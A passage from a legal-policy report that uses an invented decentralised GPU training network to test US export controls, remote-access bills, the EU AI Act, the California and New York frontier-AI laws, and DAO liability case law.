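No single owner comes near the limit, so the rule affects a network only if its owners' machines are counted together. BIS does count "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites joined by a network, even if only digitally, into a single system, so that they pool capacity, share work and hold copies of the same data. That definition fits a training network fairly well, since its machines share one job and keep copies of the same model, although it was presumably written for cloud companies with several sites. A court might still doubt that a server in someone's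 home is a data centre.

Suppose a company in Shanghai openly proposes the invented network's large run. If the machines are linked data centres and the run counts as computing power supplied for that company, the network is seven times over the limit. Each owner outside the United States who knew about the proposal could then need a licence for their own chips.

The argument is much weaker if the proposer is a pseudonymous account. The rule depends on where an entity has its headquarters, but a wallet has no headquarters, and neither does a DAO that has never registered as a legal body. Chinese companies could also download the finished model, but that would give them a model rather than computing power.

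Owners in the United States appear to be outside this part of the rule. A chip that stays in the United States is not an export, and BIS uses the term "transfer (in-country)" for a change of user or use within a foreign country. An American could therefore rent eight B200s to the company in Shanghai, subject to the catch-all controls, while a Canadian might have to ask whether the rental was part of something larger.

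The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a US-based company or belongs to one. A GPU owner in São Paulo who wants to add a second server now needs somebody to get that licence. The licence requirement may slow the growth of a permissionless network more than any check on its customers would.

### The Remote Access Security Act

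BIS issued the November rule under its existing power over exports and transfers of chips. The Remote Access Security Act would give the agency power over remote access even if no chip is exported or transferred. The House first passed a version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced it as H.R. 2683 in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

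Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced their own version, S. 3519, the month before. Their announcement, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025), gives the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could require a licence for the rental if it found a risk to national security.

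The two texts define remote access very differently. Latham & Watkins is the source for the House wording, and *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an undated brief by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is the source for the Senate's.

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose access** | Any "foreign person" | A "foreign person of concern": the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, entities located or headquartered there, and people subject to their jurisdiction. Hong Kong and Macau count too |
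| **Access to what** | Anything subject to US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which specifies sensitive goods such as advanced chips |
| **By what route** | "a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service" | A "cloud infrastructure service", which means IaaS as the US standards agency NIST defines it |

Neither version would restrict anyone until BIS wrote regulations specifying which items and users needed a licence. The House text also applies only where the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious national security or foreign policy risk.

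IAPS thinks the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow. It covers "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), where a customer rents bare machines to train a model, but not "platform as a service" (PaaS), where the cloud company also manages the operating system and tools. A restricted customer could therefore avoid the law by training the same model on a managed service. IAPS recommends adding PaaS, including managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model.

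IAPS is more cautious about extending controls beyond chips. The House text seems broad enough to cover software as a service, meaning finished programs that customers use over the internet. BIS could then control foreigners' access to American AI models as well as to chips. IAPS does not rule this out, but it wants Congress to set limits on any such power it grants.

Neither definition mentions peer-to-peer rental. The House text would still cover it, whether the chip belongs to Amazon or to a student, because it requires only that a foreign person use a network connection to access a controlled item in another location.

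The Senate text is harder to apply. NIST says that an IaaS customer can "deploy and run arbitrary software", including operating systems. An Akash customer sends a container, which carries its own programs but normally relies on the operating system of the owner's machine. Container rental therefore falls between IaaS and PaaS. The IAPS amendment would remove the doubt about whether the Senate text covers GPU marketplaces, although it was probably not written for that purpose.

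NIST also expects a cloud service to pool its resources among many customers and let each of them scale up quickly. A GPU marketplace as a whole can do both, so it looks like a cloud service even though one person renting out eight GPUs can do very little of either. A bill meant to cover these marketplaces would be clearer if it named them explicitly.

Both texts are hard to apply to training networks, because only the owner logs in to each machine. Under the House text, a regulator could argue that someone who sends instructions to 300 machines has the required "access" to them through a network connection. That argument fails under the Senate text because the sender cannot run arbitrary software on the machines.

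The bill was still pending in the Senate on 30 July 2026, when Freshfields suggested that it might pass as part of the annual defence bill. The version of the defence bill released on 8 December requires a licence for remote access, but it was not yet law.

A milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, appeared in June 2026. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. A large cloud company may have plenty to report, but someone renting out GPUs on Akash could report little more than a wallet address and a container.

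### Three suppliers in the invented network

One of the 300 owners, say a woman in Canada, might rent out her eight B200s on a GPU marketplace between training runs. She would see a wallet address, a deposit and a container. The November rule does not forbid her to serve an anonymous customer, and her server alone is far below the TPP limit.

If the customer is a restricted company that also uses hundreds of other machines, the GPU owner's liability will depend on what she knew. US export regulations count "an awareness of a high probability" as knowledge, and they allow officials to infer it from "willful avoidance of facts". Not knowing the customer's name is probably not enough to count as knowledge. An owner who ignored a message saying that the job was for a Chinese military laboratory would be in serious legal trouble, whether or not the rules set a limit on total processing performance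 (TPP).

The dormant IaaS rule would not apply to her because she is not a US person. An American owner would have needed the customer's name and address, which the marketplace doesn't collect, so they would have had to check the customer's identity themselves, use a marketplace that did it for them, or stop renting to strangers.

Another supplier owns no hardware and rents eight B200s from a large cloud company, a conventional business that has the supplier's payment details and can cut off their access. If the supplier offers the machines on a GPU marketplace, they are a reseller, and a revived IaaS rule could make a US cloud company require its foreign resellers to check their customers. If the supplier connects the machines to a training network, they are an ordinary cloud customer running a program, and nobody further down the chain needs checking.

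KYC duties can probably reach permissionless networks most easily through the big cloud companies that rent machines to some of the networks' operators. If 100 of the invented network's 300 operators rented from these companies, the companies' checks would identify those 100 without placing a new duty on anyone who keeps a server at home. The companies still wouldn't know that their customers were working on the same model unless they compared records.

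The last supplier lives in Iran and already has a server of B200s, which somebody must have exported without a licence. Rules about remote access do not help, because the supplier is providing computing power to foreigners instead of receiving it. The supplier also downloads the latest copy of the model each round. US export controls generally exempt published software and technology, and the November rule deleted a control on AI model weights that the government had never enforced.

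Payment is the bigger legal risk. If the foundation is American, sending tokens to someone in Iran could violate US sanctions, and civil penalties can apply even if the sender didn't know where the recipient lived. The foundation could screen participants by internet address, a measure Latham & Watkins suggests to cloud companies, though people can easily evade it with a virtual private network. A system such as Agora could screen people before they join, since Pluralis's Authorizer already controls who gets in. On a network like Bittensor, the chain would still register the person, and a validator would have to decline to score their work.

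### What the checks would cost and catch

The burden of a KYC duty depends mostly on the size of the rental. Suppose an identity check costs $1.50. An owner who rents out a gaming card for two hours at 40 cents an hour earns 80 cents, just over half the cost of the check. A server with eight B200s, rented for a week at $4 per chip per hour, earns almost $5,400, so the cost of the check hardly matters.

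Privacy is harder to protect when every supplier has to check customers' identities. A customer who rents from fifty GPU owners would have to send identity documents to fifty strangers, any of whom could lose or misuse them. A marketplace company such as io.net could check each customer once for all the owners it lists and keep the documents itself.

Akash could do something similar without a central company. Its auditors already sign statements about owners' machines, and a trusted checker could sign statements about customers. An owner would see that the checker had verified the customer, but not the customer's name. Somebody would still have to decide whose signatures counted, and customers who refused to be identified could rent from owners in countries that did not require identity checks.

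On a GPU marketplace, identity checks would identify the customer, who matters most because they direct the job. A restricted company could still get past the checks, but only by using a front. On a training network, the same checks would identify nobody because the GPU owners have no customers.

The amount of computing power at stake is another reason to start with large suppliers. IAPS cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s abroad, which would increase its total supply by about 60%. All the chips in the invented network equal about 5,500 H100s, less than 1% of the rented amount. A duty on companies like io.net and owners of data-centre servers would cover most of the computing power that permissionless networks could offer a restricted customer. Extending it to everyone who rents out a gaming card would add thousands of small suppliers but very little computing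 power.

Customers could avoid the duty by renting from many suppliers too small to be covered by it, a practice called compute structuring. A marketplace company could detect this by adding up each customer's rentals in its own records. On Akash, anyone can add up the leases taken out by one wallet, but a customer can open as many wallets as they like.

### The EU, the UK and China

As of 2025, neither the EU nor the UK had a general rule requiring anyone who rents out computing power to identify their customers, and no proposal for one had made much progress. The EU's AI Act puts its duties on those who develop, supply or use AI systems, not on those who rent out the machines.

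The nearest EU equivalent is in the Digital Services Act, which requires large and medium-sized online marketplaces to identify traders who sell to consumers. A marketplace must collect a trader's name, contact details, identity document and payment account details before the trader can start selling. Applied to GPU rental, this rule would identify the owners of the machines but not the customers, whom the US proposals aim to identify. It would also miss most AI training, since the customers are usually businesses rather than consumers.

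The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under security rules. It covers the protection of the data centres but does not address who rents them.

China already controls this market more tightly than the American proposals would. Companies need a telecommunications licence to sell cloud computing there, and the big Chinese cloud providers verify customers' real identities. The authorities have also treated cryptocurrency business as illegal financial activity since 2021. A GPU owner in China who rents to strangers for tokens therefore risks breaking the law, whoever the customer is. However, a network that admits anonymous participants has no way of detecting that the owner is in China.

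## Who counts as the developer of a jointly trained model

AI statutes put most of their duties on a model's developer, not on the people who own or rent the machines. The EU's AI Act calls the responsible party a "provider", and the laws of California and New York call it a "frontier developer". A company that trains a model in its own data centre and releases it under its own name clearly fits both terms. The invented network splits this work between several parties, and none of them fits either term as clearly.

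### The EU's definition of a provider

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also set the 10^23 figure, quote the Act's definition and explain how the Commission reads it. A provider meets four conditions:

- It is a person, a company, a public authority or some "other body".
- It develops a general-purpose model, or has others develop one.
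- It places the model on the EU market, which means being the first to supply it there in the course of a commercial activity.
- It does this under its own name or trademark.

A provider can be anywhere in the world and need not charge for the model. Uploading the model to a public repository that people in the EU can download from is enough to place it on the market. The term "other body" is vague enough that it might cover a DAO that never registered as a legal entity.

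A network that gives its model away might argue that this is not a commercial activity. The Commission disregarded some small models when it chose the 10^23 figure, because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research. But the hypothetical network pays its GPU owners in tokens, and its foundation gains if a successful model raises the token's price. A court would probably find its work more commercial than a university laboratory's.

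The Commission also gives examples of who the provider is when several parties are involved:

| Situation | Provider, in the Commission's view |
|---|---|
| A develops a model and uploads it to a repository that C runs | A |
| B develops a model on A's behalf, and A releases it | A |
| Various people or organisations develop a model for a consortium, which releases it | Usually the consortium's coordinator, but possibly the consortium itself |

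The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a network that disagrees will probably have to argue its case in court.

### Finding the coordinator

Covenant AI was plainly the coordinator of Covenant-72B, because it directed the training and released the model under its own name, even though others did the computing. Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, is in the same position as C in the Commission's first example and is not a provider. Pluralis would be just as easy to identify as the coordinator of its model, but that model is probably too small to count as general-purpose.

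The hypothetical network has two plausible coordinators, the proposer and the foundation. The proposer planned the training run but may do nothing more after the vote, while the foundation controls the money throughout. If the foundation also publishes the model under the network's name, it meets all four conditions, because paying others to train a model is a way of having it developed.

The company that wrote the training software supplied a tool, and would be the provider only if it took on the role that Covenant AI had. The GPU owners and validators resemble the people who develop a model for a consortium, whom the Commission does not treat as providers. The token holders could collectively be the provider, since the Commission accepts that a consortium may itself be responsible.

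All this assumes that the foundation releases the model. If the network works like Covenant-72B, every GPU owner has a complete copy, and any of them could publish it first. If an owner uploaded the weights from an anonymous account, the foundation would have had the model developed without placing it on the market, and the uploader would have placed it on the market after doing only one three-hundredth of the computing. A court could decide that this share was enough to count as developing the model, but otherwise nobody would meet the whole definition.

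A network might also try to stay out of the EU. If its licence clearly rules out distribution and use there, and a startup in Lyon builds the model into a product anyway, the European Commission would treat the startup as the model's provider. The startup would then have to document a training run it had no part in. It also could not use the Act's exemption for open-source models, which requires a licence without such restrictions.

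### What the provider owes at each size

The small run would produce a general-purpose model. The large run's model would also be presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings more duties and removes the open-source exemption.

| Duty | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
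| Authorised representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | Yes |
| Evaluating the model and reducing systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No | Yes |

The notification may be due long before there is a model to release, in which case the Commission would be looking for a future provider. Providers have to estimate a training run's compute before it starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will pass 10^25 FLOP. The invented network's proposal contains enough detail for that estimate, so the two weeks would probably begin when the token holders approve it.

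The cybersecurity requirement is even harder to meet. It covers the model and, where appropriate, its physical infrastructure, which here means 2,400 chips belonging to 300 people. The foundation could set rules for their machines but has no practical way to inspect them. The Commission also counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident. This makes little sense when the parameters are sent to every participant and are due to be published, though protecting the machines from sabotage would still be useful.

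The duty to assess systemic risk lasts from the start of the main training run through the model's use. A company that releases a model usually has staff who can keep doing this work. The invented network's budget covers only training, so its token holders would have to vote to fund further assessments, possibly for years.

An authorised representative gives the authorities someone to deal with inside the EU. A foundation in Switzerland or the Cayman Islands could appoint one without much trouble, and would have to do so before releasing the large model. An unregistered DAO could vote to appoint one, but somebody would still have to sign the agreement on its behalf.

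### Whether token rewards are monetisation

The open-source exemption has three conditions. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model must be public. Nobody may monetise access to the model.

In each of the European Commission's examples of monetisation, the provider gets something from the user. The provider charges for commercial use, requires users to buy support, or keeps the model on its own platform and shows users advertisements. In the invented network, the foundation pays tokens to the people who train the model, and users can download it for free. Those payments are a cost of making the model, as engineers' salaries would be, so they are probably not monetisation.

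The exemption would be hard to claim if users had to hold or spend tokens to get the model. It would not cover the unextractable models that Long and colleagues propose, because the network would keep the weights and charge for access.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers a free model that enriches its founders by raising the price of a token they hold. The Commission says that monetisation includes strategies other than charging a price, so the exemption could be challenged. But it also allows a company to sell optional services alongside a free model, so indirect profit does not always rule out the exemption. The exemption should still apply if holding the token gives no better access to the model.

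Asking users for personal data can disqualify the provider from the exemption, just as charging them can, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. A host could therefore verify who downloads a model as a reasonable safety measure, but the provider could lose the exemption if someone used the same data for marketing.

With the exemption, the small run's provider has only two duties, which are to have a copyright policy and to summarise the training content. These are a small burden for a foundation with a treasury, but they are harder for a proposer who bought part of the data on an exchange and may not know where it came from.

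### Counting the compute and contesting the result

Under the guidelines, when developers make a model by averaging several sets of weights, the compute used for all of those sets counts towards the total. The GPU owners in the large run therefore cannot avoid the thresholds by claiming that each of them trained a separate, smaller model.

It is harder to say whether compute spent on rejected updates counts towards the training total. Covenant-72B's training rejected about 30% of the updates participants submitted. The European Commission counts compute that contributes to a model's abilities, and a rejected update doesn't change the model. If a network with the same rejection rate used 1.4×10^25 FLOP in all, slightly less than 10^25 would have gone into accepted updates. Excluding the rejected updates would therefore put the model just under the systemic-risk threshold.

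Yet the Commission takes the opposite approach to synthetic data, which is training text that another model has written. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because it needed all of them to find the best. A validator that picks the best updates does something similar. Leaving out the rejected work would be unwise for a network so close to the threshold. The invented network's large run would exceed the threshold even without three-tenths of its compute, at 1.4×10^25.

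The provider of the large run could instead argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Under the Act, systemic risk comes from "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The network has a good case, since its model would be about as capable as one a data centre could train with 7×10^24 FLOP. The Commission would consider benchmark scores and how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It would disregard any safeguards the provider had added, because reducing a risk doesn't show that the risk never existed.

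The provider has to prove this case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. A network that ignored the notification rule because it had no obvious provider would lose the chance to argue its case at the outset, and the Commission could classify the model on its own initiative and fine whoever it found responsible.

### Networks that start from somebody else's model

A network can also improve a model that someone else published, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2. The European Commission treats anyone who modifies a model as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. If a company trained the original with 10^24 FLOP, a network could add about 3.3×10^23 FLOP before it became a provider.

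The same rule applies to people who later adapt the network's own models. The limit is about 1.7×10^23 FLOP for the model from the small run and 6.7×10^24 for the model from the large run. Most people who fine-tune models use far less compute. Those who become providers of a general-purpose model have to document only their changes, but if the model has systemic risk, they also take on the full risk duties.

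The one-third rule can miss efficient methods. A network might use a tenth of the original training compute on reinforcement learning and end up with a much more dangerous model. The Commission describes its figure as indicative and expects to revise it as technology changes, so it could still treat such a network as a provider, though with little warning.

### Enforcing the EU's rules

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to providers with turnover below €500 million, which would include most network foundations, and it could exceed a foundation's entire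 treasury.

If the foundation is the provider, the AI Office could use these powers to ask for the proposal, the validators' records and the training code, and to tell the foundation to take the model down from the host. Even if the foundation complied, the 300 owners would still have their copies. Demanding changes to the run during training would be more effective, because the foundation could stop funding the run.

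If the provider is a pseudonymous proposer, the AI Office would first have to identify them. The Act covers individuals, so one person would owe the same duties as a company, including the duty to evaluate a model that took 2,400 chips to train.

Providers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice. Those that choose another method must explain it, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information. Signing the code might cost a small foundation less than writing its own compliance plan.

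### California's frontier developer

California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it. The large run uses a fifth of that number, so nobody in the invented network is a frontier developer at either size.

Decentralised runs are growing, so the definition is still worth testing on a bigger one. Suppose the network plans a run of 1.1×10^26 FLOP, shared equally among its 300 owners. Each owner would use about 3.7×10^23 FLOP, far too little to make any of them a frontier developer. But the proposer "initiated" the training in the ordinary sense of the word and intended to use the whole amount. The definition does not depend on who controls the machines. California's wording therefore suits a training network better than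 the EU's, because it can apply to the person who started the run even if somebody else publishes the result.

The token holders, who approved the run, and the foundation, which released the money, might also count as having initiated it if "person" includes them. SB 53 does not define "person" or mention people acting as a group, so a court would have to look to general California law to decide whether a loose group of token holders could be one person. A regulator could more safely treat the foundation as a person if it has registered as a legal entity.

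Any frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, giving, among other things, the release date, the intended uses and a way for the public to get in touch. Sending the unfinished model to the GPU owners each round would not trigger this duty, because the Act excludes sharing a model mainly to develop it. A frontier developer must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

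The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose gross revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million the year before. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large frontier developers. A network's foundation would probably earn far less than $500 million, so it could be required to publish a transparency report but face none of these penalties if it didn't.

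Affiliates are people or companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. GPU owners with one server each do not control the foundation, so their incomes would not count. But a large company that held most of the voting tokens might control the foundation indirectly, in which case its revenue would count. This would make it harder for a wealthy company to avoid the law by training its model through a network it secretly ran.

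A California Assembly committee analysis describes the law's targets as developers of the "most powerful and expensive models", which explains why the law is lenient towards small developers. The legislature foresaw that models from smaller companies might also become dangerous and require another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider how easily outsiders can verify whether the law covers someone. For a public training run, that should favour compute over revenue as the criterion, since outsiders don't know a pseudonymous proposer's income.

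*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes how California's decisions affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. If California lowered the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, the large run would have a frontier developer. That developer would still owe only the lighter duties unless the revenue test also changed.

### New York's group of persons

New York's RAISE Act covers a network more clearly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but objected that it set broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature then agreed on amendments that bring the law close to California's and take effect on 1 January 2027.

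New York's amendments, set out in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), use the same definition of a frontier developer as SB 53. But they also define "person" to include "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". For the giant run, New York could therefore treat the proposer, the foundation and the voters who approved the plan as a single developer, without having to show that any one of them had used 10^26 operations.

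It is less clear who belongs to such a group. People acting in concert normally share a plan. The proposer and the foundation share one, and the token holders who voted for the run at least endorsed it. A GPU owner who read the proposal and joined to help build the model might also belong, but an owner who let software choose the best-paying work probably doesn't. The Act does not divide the duties among a group's members, so each could wait for another to file the transparency report.

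The two state laws differ in several ways that would matter to a network:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups acting in concert** | Not mentioned | Count as a person |
| **Deadline for reporting most critical incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Highest civil penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| **Ownership disclosure** | None | Large developers must name their main owners |

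New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so one GPU owner in Brooklyn might be enough to bring the large training run within its scope.

The revenue threshold is again $500 million, which can produce strange results when the developer is a group. Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue contributes one server to a network. If the company counts as a member of the group, and the group's revenue is the sum of its members' revenues, that contribution makes the network a large frontier developer. A court might avoid this result by deciding that a minor contributor is not acting in concert with the rest. If the court instead counted only the revenue the group earned together, the network would almost certainly stay below the threshold.

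New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by compute, but amendments replaced that test with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The compute test was better suited to covering networks, because a network can gather a lot of computing power while earning almost nothing. The revenue test protects small companies, but it also exempts a network with little revenue that trains a model as powerful as a large company's.

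Large developers must also file a disclosure statement. A private company has to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it and give three contacts who will answer the state's questions. If this rule were applied to a DAO, it would have to name the owners of its biggest wallets. Anyone can see on the blockchain which wallets hold more than 5% of the tokens, but not who owns them. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

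That penalty applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement, although the amendments define a large developer but not a large model. A regulator could try to use this looser wording against a network with little revenue, but would probably fail because only large frontier developers have to file a statement.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so a network with participants across the United States may eventually have to check several definitions of "developer".

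### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that were pending in Congress by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. The bills differ in what they would require of the companies they mainly target.

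| Bill | Main requirement | Difficulty with the invented network |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan's revised version) | Evaluation by independent verification organisations, without binding federal safety standards | Somebody has to deal with the verifier and answer its questions |
| **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Every GPU owner may have the model before anyone applies for approval |
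| **SAFE AI Act** (draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and safety standards that models must meet | The training takes place on 300 people's machines, not at a company |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the first version set duties by developer size. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said the bill focused on a "handful of companies". A network would be hard to classify by size, since its foundation may have five employees while its members own equipment worth many millions of dollars.

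The MONITOR Act's approval rule could work on a network with a clear publisher, because the foundation would apply for approval and the regulator could refuse it. But the model would still be on the owners' machines after a refusal, and an owner abroad could publish it the same day. To prevent this, the regulator would have to act before training finished, or the network would have to split the model so that no owner held all of it.

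The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering a training run in progress. It would require tests before a developer uses a model internally or releases it. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or how many resources go into developing them. On Agora, CAISI could have enforced such a limit through Pluralis, which controlled the first and last stages of the model. On the invented network, CAISI would need the foundation to stop the payments or the validators to stop accepting work.

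The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. Who counts as the developer would then matter much more than it does for a missing report, because a victim would have a reason to sue whichever member of the network had money. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

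The final text's definition of a developer will determine whether any of the three would bind someone in the invented network. New York's wording would be a useful model, since a definition that covers only single companies would leave the regulator arguing over which part of the network was the company. Without waiting for Congress, the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Token holders could vote to pay for an audit, but an auditor would want a client who could sign a contract and hand over the records.

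### The candidates compared

The EU column below applies to both of the invented network's runs. The state columns apply only to the giant run, because nobody is a frontier developer under either state's law at the two smaller sizes.

| Candidate | EU provider | California frontier developer | New York frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | Possible, if they also release the model | Best fit | Yes, alone or in a group |
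| **Software company** | Only if it also coordinates the run or has it done, and releases the model | Unlikely | Possible member of a group |
| **Foundation** | Best fit, if it releases the model | Possible, because it paid for the run | Best fit, with the proposer |
| **Token holders** | Possible, as a body | Uncertain | Possible, as a group |
| **Validators** | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible members of a group |
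| **GPU owners** | Unlikely | No, because each uses too little compute | Possible members of a group |
| **Host of the weights** | No | No | No |

In the EU, a jointly trained model is most likely to have no legal developer if the people who organise the training run leave its release to a stranger. A foundation could try to do this on purpose by paying for the training, publishing nothing, and waiting for one of the 300 owners to upload the weights. If its messages showed that it had arranged the upload, a court could treat the release as the foundation's own. If it had only expected someone to upload the weights, the AI Office would have a much weaker case.

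## When token holders, programmers and operators are liable

A foundation that pays for a training run but leaves a stranger to release the model hopes to avoid responsibility because somebody else released it. Founders of cryptocurrency services have tried similar strategies, either handing control to a DAO or publishing software that nobody could change. US courts have ruled on both. The cases concern money rather than AI, but they are the closest precedents for a training network.

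### A company handed to its users

From 2019 a company called bZeroX ran the bZx Protocol, a service on which anyone with a crypto wallet could bet borrowed money on the prices of cryptocurrencies. The company's administrator keys let it change the code, pause trading and move deposits. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, and dissolved. The service kept running and collecting fees as before.

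The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued the DAO itself, and in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023) the US District Court for the Northern District of California held it liable. The statute applies to any "person", which includes associations, and the judge treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that acts together without registering as a company. Crypto organisations argued in briefs that the token holders' votes did not amount to running the service. The judge disagreed because the votes decided how to use the keys.

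The DAO had run an unregistered exchange, acted as an unregistered broker and failed to check its customers' identities. The penalty was $214,514 for each violation, or $643,542 in total. The judge also ordered the website's closure, remarking that this might be the only way to enforce the ban on further violations. According to the CFTC (2023), the order also applied to companies that provided the site's hosting or domain name.

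Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explains that anyone who did so risked identifying themselves as a member. The CFTC therefore won by default, and the judge took its account of the facts as true. A default judgment has limited value as a precedent, and this one did not order any individual token holder to pay.

### When every token holder is a partner

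Users of the same service brought a more threatening case against its members. In November 2021 a hacker used a phishing email to obtain a developer's private keys and stole about $55 million of users' cryptocurrency. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but the victims said full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen victims, who had lost $1.7 million in total, sued the founders, their companies and two investors for negligence.

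The plaintiffs in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023) argued that the token holders were a general partnership. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership even if they never meant to. Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of them. The US District Court for the Southern District of California allowed the claim to proceed. The judge considered whether the token holders had a say in management, a share of the profits and a stake in the business. Token holders could vote on proposals, including proposals to pay themselves from the treasury, much as a company pays dividends. On this reasoning, everyone who held a token was a partner, however small their holding.

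The defendants called this a radical expansion of partnership law. The judge answered that they could have registered a company with limited liability but chose not to. He also quoted co-founder Kyle Kistner, who had said publicly that the founders would be unable to comply with regulators because "we've given it all to the community".

The judge dismissed the founders' two companies from the case because the victims had not alleged that either held tokens. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* notes that a judge at this stage must accept the victims' version of the facts. The ruling therefore means only that the token holders could be liable if the victims proved their case.

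### When only active members are partners

Lido is a staking service, which locks up users' cryptocurrency to help run the Ethereum blockchain and passes on the rewards. It had around 70 staff, according to The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange and sold them at a loss about a month later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025). He sued Lido DAO and four venture capital firms, claiming that the tokens were securities that Lido should have registered.

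In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California allowed Samuels to sue Lido as a general partnership. He rejected the defence that Lido was just autonomous software, which was one of the defences raised. The DAO did not appear in its own name, but a company called Dolphin CL appeared "with respect to" it.

The judge in the Lido case was more selective than the judge in the bZx case about who the partners were. Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly could be partners because Samuels alleged that they had taken part in running the DAO. Robot Ventures was also an investor, but Samuels had not alleged that it took part in governance, so the judge dismissed it from the case. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) identifies meaningful participation as the basis of the ruling. The ruling again came before trial, and Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape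 for DAOs* notes that the court was unsure exactly who Lido's partners were.

Miles Jennings, the general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, called the decision a huge blow to decentralised governance and said that even a forum post might now make someone liable, ForkLog reports. His firm was a defendant, and Samuels alleged much more than forum posts. But Chhabria did not say how much participation is enough. If any vote counts, even voting against a dangerous project is participation, and the ruling gives cautious token holders a reason not to vote.

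### Code that nobody owns and the people who wrote it

Tornado Cash is a mixing service that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot tell which deposit funded which withdrawal. Its main smart contracts are immutable because the developers gave up the ability to change them. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted the service in 2022, alleging that North Korean hackers and others used it to launder money.

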